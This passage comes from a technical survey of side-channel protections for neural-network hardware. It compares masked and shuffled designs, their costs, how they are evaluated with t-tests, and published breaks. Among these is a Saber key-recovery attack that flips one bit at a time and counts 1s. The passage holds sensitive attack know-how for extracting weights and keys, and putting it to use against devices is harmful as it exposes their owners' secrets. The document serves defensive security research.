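| Separate order for each share | 256 | 4,096 |
| One order for all shares | 496 | 17,296 |

Azouaoui and colleagues preferred separate orders, because shuffling all the shares together doesn't work well for masked multiplications. With n shares and N operations, these multiplications need n² separate orders, and each order takes about N·log₂N random bits. Two shares and 16 operations therefore need 256 bits in total.

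The factors in the table hold only if the traces reveal nothing about the order of the shuffled operations. On an ARM Cortex-M3 with four shares, an attacker who had studied the chip could read the order of four operations completely, so shuffling gave no protection. With 16 operations, shuffling should have cut the information about each share to a sixteenth, but the reduction was only 8%. With eight shares, an 8% reduction per share would multiply the attacker's work by about 2 instead of 16⁸ (roughly four billion).

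Udvarhelyi, Bronchain and Standaert, in *Security Analysis of Deterministic Re-Keying with Masking & Shuffling*, recovered a shuffled order from a single trace of a Cortex-M0. They also showed that masking combines poorly with re-keying, which derives temporary keys so that an attacker sees each one used on only a few different inputs. An attacker can repeat an input until the noise added by masking averages out, then attack the re-keying as if the masking weren't there, so the total effort is the sum of the two attacks rather than their product. The efforts also add when masking is combined with shuffling and the attacker can recover the order first.

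### Which conditions a neural network meets

Azouaoui and colleagues conclude that combining masking with shuffling is worthwhile when the device has moderate but sufficient noise, the computation has many independent operations, and random numbers are slow to generate. Otherwise, it is better to use the extra running time for more shares.

Neural networks have enough independent operations, since a layer may have a thousand neurons, compared with 16 similar operations in AES. Generating random numbers can also take many cycles. Azouaoui and colleagues compared figures of 8 and 64 cycles for 32 random bits, while the masked software of Athanasiou and colleagues needed about 230 on a desktop processor. But reusing random numbers within a layer removes most of this overhead.

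Noise is harder to get, because hardware that produces more of it tends to have less to shuffle. A small microcontroller can reorder nearly all its calculations but usually produces little noise, while an accelerator that computes a whole layer at once is noisy but has no neurons left to reorder. Brosch and colleagues recommend shuffling for accelerators that perform fewer than 15 calculations at a time. For example, an accelerator that runs eight neurons in parallel would process a layer of 1,024 neurons in 128 groups, which it could shuffle while still getting some noise from the parallel work. Shuffling would also help against an EM probe that can isolate a single unit, because the unit would work on different neurons in different traces.

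If the weights are unshared, a device computes a neuron's weighted sum separately on each share. It could therefore process the first shares in one order and the second shares in another, which would give the larger factor of N². BoMaNet's adder can't do this because it needs both shares at once.

### A broken combination from cryptography

Researchers have broken masking combined with shuffling in cryptography, but apparently not on a neural network. In 2021, a team attacked Saber, a method for agreeing on encryption keys, on an ARM Cortex-M4. No version with both defences was available, so the team added Fisher–Yates shuffling to an existing first-order masked version.

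The team trained neural networks to read the bits of a secret 256-bit message without knowing the masks. Shuffling hid the positions of the bits, so the networks could recover only the number of 1s from a trace. The team then altered the encrypted message to flip one bit at a time. If the number of 1s went up, the flipped bit had been 0; otherwise it had been 1. This took 257 decryptions, each repeated ten times, for a total of 2,570 traces. Recovering the long-term key took 24 times as many. Backlund, Ngo and colleagues (2022) also recovered the key from a masked and shuffled version of Kyber in *Secret Key Recovery Attacks on Masked and Shuffled Implementations of CRYSTALS-Kyber*.

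The attack worked because shuffling doesn't change the number of 1s. Shuffling doesn't change a neuron's final sum either, and an attacker can change one input at a time, so a masked and shuffled network may have a similar weakness.

### How the baseline changes the ranking

Overheads are ratios, so they depend on the unprotected design as much as on the defence. The area-delay product is one attempt to make them comparable. It multiplies the number of lookup tables and flip-flops by the number of clock cycles. The table lists this product for the masked designs from Aysu's group.

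| Design | Increase in latency | Increase in area | Increase in area-delay product | Area-delay product when masked (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet | 2.3 times | 2.3 times | 5.2 times | 0.6 |
| BoMaNet | 1.03 times | 5.9 times | 6.1 times | 51 |
| BoMaNet with Kogge-Stone adder | 1.03 times | 5.5 times | 5.7 times | 48 |
| ModuloNET | 1.0003 times | 3.6 times | 3.6 times | 31 |

BoMaNet has a far lower latency overhead than MaskedNet, but its masked area-delay product is 80 times as large. Dubey and colleagues consider that comparison unfair, because the product was already 68 times as large before masking. By their reckoning, the factor by which masking increases the product is only 80/68, or about 1.18, times as large for BoMaNet as for MaskedNet.

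The overhead is the right figure for someone adding masking to an existing design, but someone choosing a chip needs absolute figures. Even the absolute area-delay product may not be enough. BoMaNet takes 122 milliseconds per image, so it can't keep up with a camera that records 30 images per second, however small the circuit is.

Area figures can also cover different resources. Méndez Real and Salvador list MaskedNet's overhead as 1.3 times for memory blocks, less than half their figure for lookup tables. Breier and colleagues cite BoMaNet's 5.9 times alongside the 64% for Maji's chip, although only the 64% includes memory. BoMaNet uses 163 memory blocks with or without masking, so including them would lower its overhead.

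Overhead also depends on the program. Narkthong and colleagues found that ShuffleV's basic version slowed AES by 3.1%, but neural networks took 9% to 13% more cycles. Energy figures are especially hard to compare because some cover a single operation and others a complete inference. Maji's chip, for example, uses 5.5 times as much energy per MAC. If MACs accounted for a third of an inference's energy and the rest stayed the same, the whole inference would use 2.5 times as much.

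### What a clean t-test proves

Several masked designs passed a t-test with two million traces, usually a million for a fixed input and a million for random inputs. Sources don't always count the traces the same way. *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024) describes ModuloNET's test as using up to one million traces, probably because it counts only one group.

The number of traces determines the smallest leak that the test can find. With a million traces in each group, a score of 4.5 corresponds to a difference in average power of

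4.5 · √(2/1,000,000) ≈ 0.0064

standard deviations of the noise. A smaller difference will usually escape the test. If the two groups' averages are the only signal, this difference corresponds to an SNR of about 0.00001. By the 28/ρ² rule, CPA on such a leak would take about 2.8 million traces. A clean test is therefore reasonable evidence against a first-order attack at one moment with a similar number of traces.

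But the test examines each moment separately, while an attacker can combine leakage from several moments. In the worst case, a convolutional layer that uses a weight 676 times could leak just below the threshold each time. If the noise were independent, combining all the uses would reduce the number of traces needed from 2.8 million to about 4,100. This is mainly a concern for hiding, because sound masking should leave no first-order leakage to combine.

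The result also applies only to the order, device and temperature tested. ModuloNET's repaired version passed at room temperature but leaked when hot. A first-order test doesn't cover second-order attacks, and a test on one FPGA doesn't cover another with different wiring.

A lower score may not mean the weights leak less. When Kurian and colleagues varied the weights in the first two layers of EfficientNet, scores in the later layers fell by 54% to 77%, although those layers had only one version of their weights. The inputs to the later layers had become more random, which adds variance to the test. An attacker who can work out those inputs would not face the same variance.

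The t-test also compares only averages, unlike the Anderson–Darling test that Mikulec and colleagues used. That test sorts the measurements from both groups together, with n from each, and computes

A² = Σ (2Mᵢ − i)² / (i·(2n − i))

for i from 1 to 2n − 1, where Mᵢ is the number of measurements from the first group among the i lowest. If the groups have the same distribution, about half of the i lowest come from the first group, so 2Mᵢ − i stays small. A value above 11.18 is about as unlikely to occur by chance as a t-score beyond 4.5.

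Mikulec and colleagues tried both tests on the shuffled software of Puškáč and colleagues, with 25,000 traces per group. In the example they show in detail, only the Anderson–Darling test crossed its threshold, at three of 108,300 moments. Chance alone would produce at least one crossing in about half of all tests with that many moments. Crossings also became clearer in the other settings as the number of traces grew, which is better evidence of a leak.

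The attack on a weight's exponent used 50,000 traces and relied on the assumption that the weight was a multiple of 0.0001 between −0.5 and 0.5, which leaves only 14 possible exponents. It would need to work on more weights to rule out luck.

### What a failed attack proves

A failed attack shows only that that method didn't work on those traces. Against MACPruning, ordinary CPA failed on most of the important weights, but Casalino and colleagues recovered nearly all of them after sorting the same traces.

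Attack trials can also use too few traces to test the defence at all, as with BlackJack's 1,000. A useful trial needs enough traces for the expected attack to succeed, and an attacker who knows how the defence works.

### The main designs compared

The table lists each design's overhead relative to its own unprotected version, where available. A dash means there appears to be no later published break or repair.

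| Design | Platform and network | Defence | Cost | Designers' evidence | Later break or repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet (2020) | FPGA, binarized | Masking, with a hidden sign bit | 2.3 times the cycles, 2.7 times the lookup tables | First-order attacks failed with 100,000 traces; second-order attack succeeded with 3,700 | ModuloNET removed the separate sign bit |
| BoMaNet (2020) | FPGA, binarized | Boolean masking | 3.5% more cycles, 5.4 times the lookup tables | T-test with 2 million traces; input layer inconclusive | – |
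| BoMaNet with shuffling (2021) | FPGA, binarized | Boolean masking and random starting neuron | 3% more cycles, 4.8 times the lookup tables | First-order t-tests on parts of the inference | – |
| ModuloNET (2022) | FPGA, binarized | Arithmetic masking | 0.03% more cycles, 3.1 times the lookup tables | Partial proofs; t-test with 2 million traces | Mehta and colleagues repaired a share conversion, then caused leakage with heat |
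| Masked C library (2022) | Desktop and Cortex-M4, fixed-point | Masked weights and inputs | 2.4 to 5.6 times the running time | Proofs; t-test with 1 million traces on a tiny network | – |
| Maji's chip (2022) | 28-nanometre chip, power-of-two weights | Threshold implementation | 5.5 times the energy per MAC, 64% more area | T-test with 2 million traces | – |
| Fixed-point accelerator (2023) | FPGA, feedforward | Arithmetic masking | Compared only with other protected designs | Proofs for modules; t-test with 2 million traces | – |
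| Masked coprocessor (2023) | FPGA, binarized | Masked instructions | 2 times the cycles | T-test with 2 million traces; CPA failed with 1 million | – |
| BlackJack (2023) | Simulated processor, several networks | Shuffling circuit | 0.56% more time, 2.46% more area | Formal check; CPA failed with 1,000 traces | – |
| Random delays (2023) | Cortex-M4, activation functions | Delays | 2.8% to 11% more time with 4,096 inputs | T-test on 10,000 timings | Tyvodar and colleagues identified the functions and replaced the delays with constant-time code |
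| Repaired Fisher–Yates (2025) | Cortex-M4, small networks | Shuffling in software | 4% to 10% more time | CPA with 50,000 traces found only a weight's sign | Mikulec and colleagues found signs of leakage |
| ShuffleV (2025) | FPGA processor, several networks | Shuffled instructions | 9% to 13% more cycles, 23% more lookup tables | CPA narrowed four of five weights to five candidates each; it failed once dummy instructions were added | – |
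| PermuteV (2025) | FPGA processor, weighted sum | Shuffled loops | 4% to 6% more lookup tables | Strongest attack recovered 4 or 10 of 16 weights | – |
| MACPruning (2025) | Cortex-M4, image recognition | Skipped pixels | 0.6% to 2.2% more time, 1.7 to 2.6 points of accuracy | Attack measurements matched the formula | Casalino and colleagues recovered 24 of 25 important weights |
| Interchangeable weights (2025) | Edge TPU, image recognition | Random choice of weights | 3.2 to 5.6 times the running time | Lower t-scores, mostly above 4.5; no attack trial | – |

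Outsiders appear to have published tests of only ModuloNET and MACPruning, and both tests found serious weaknesses. The follow-up work on random delays and on repaired Fisher–Yates came from teams that included some of the original designers. A dash therefore usually means that nobody else has published a test of the design, not that the design passed one.

Both outside teams tested their own reconstructions because the original code wasn't public. Casalino and colleagues have since released their version of MACPruning along with the traces, so others can check the attack without building a measurement setup.
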